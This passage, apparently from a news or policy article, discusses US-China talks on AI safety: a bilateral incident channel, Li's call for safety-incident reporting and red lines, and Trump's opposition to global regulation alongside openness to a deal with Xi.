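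An incident channel avoids this problem because a government loses little by having one, even if its rival misuses it. Bessent made a similar point about keeping humans involved in military decisions, saying it had "nothing to do with competition". Li wants the two governments to go further by setting up a system for reporting safety incidents and agreeing red lines on especially dangerous behaviour. Trump is less open to such rules. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had some "bad elements" needing careful management, but that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. His objection to global rules does not exclude an arrangement between two countries, and he told Fox News that he and Xi would work on one.
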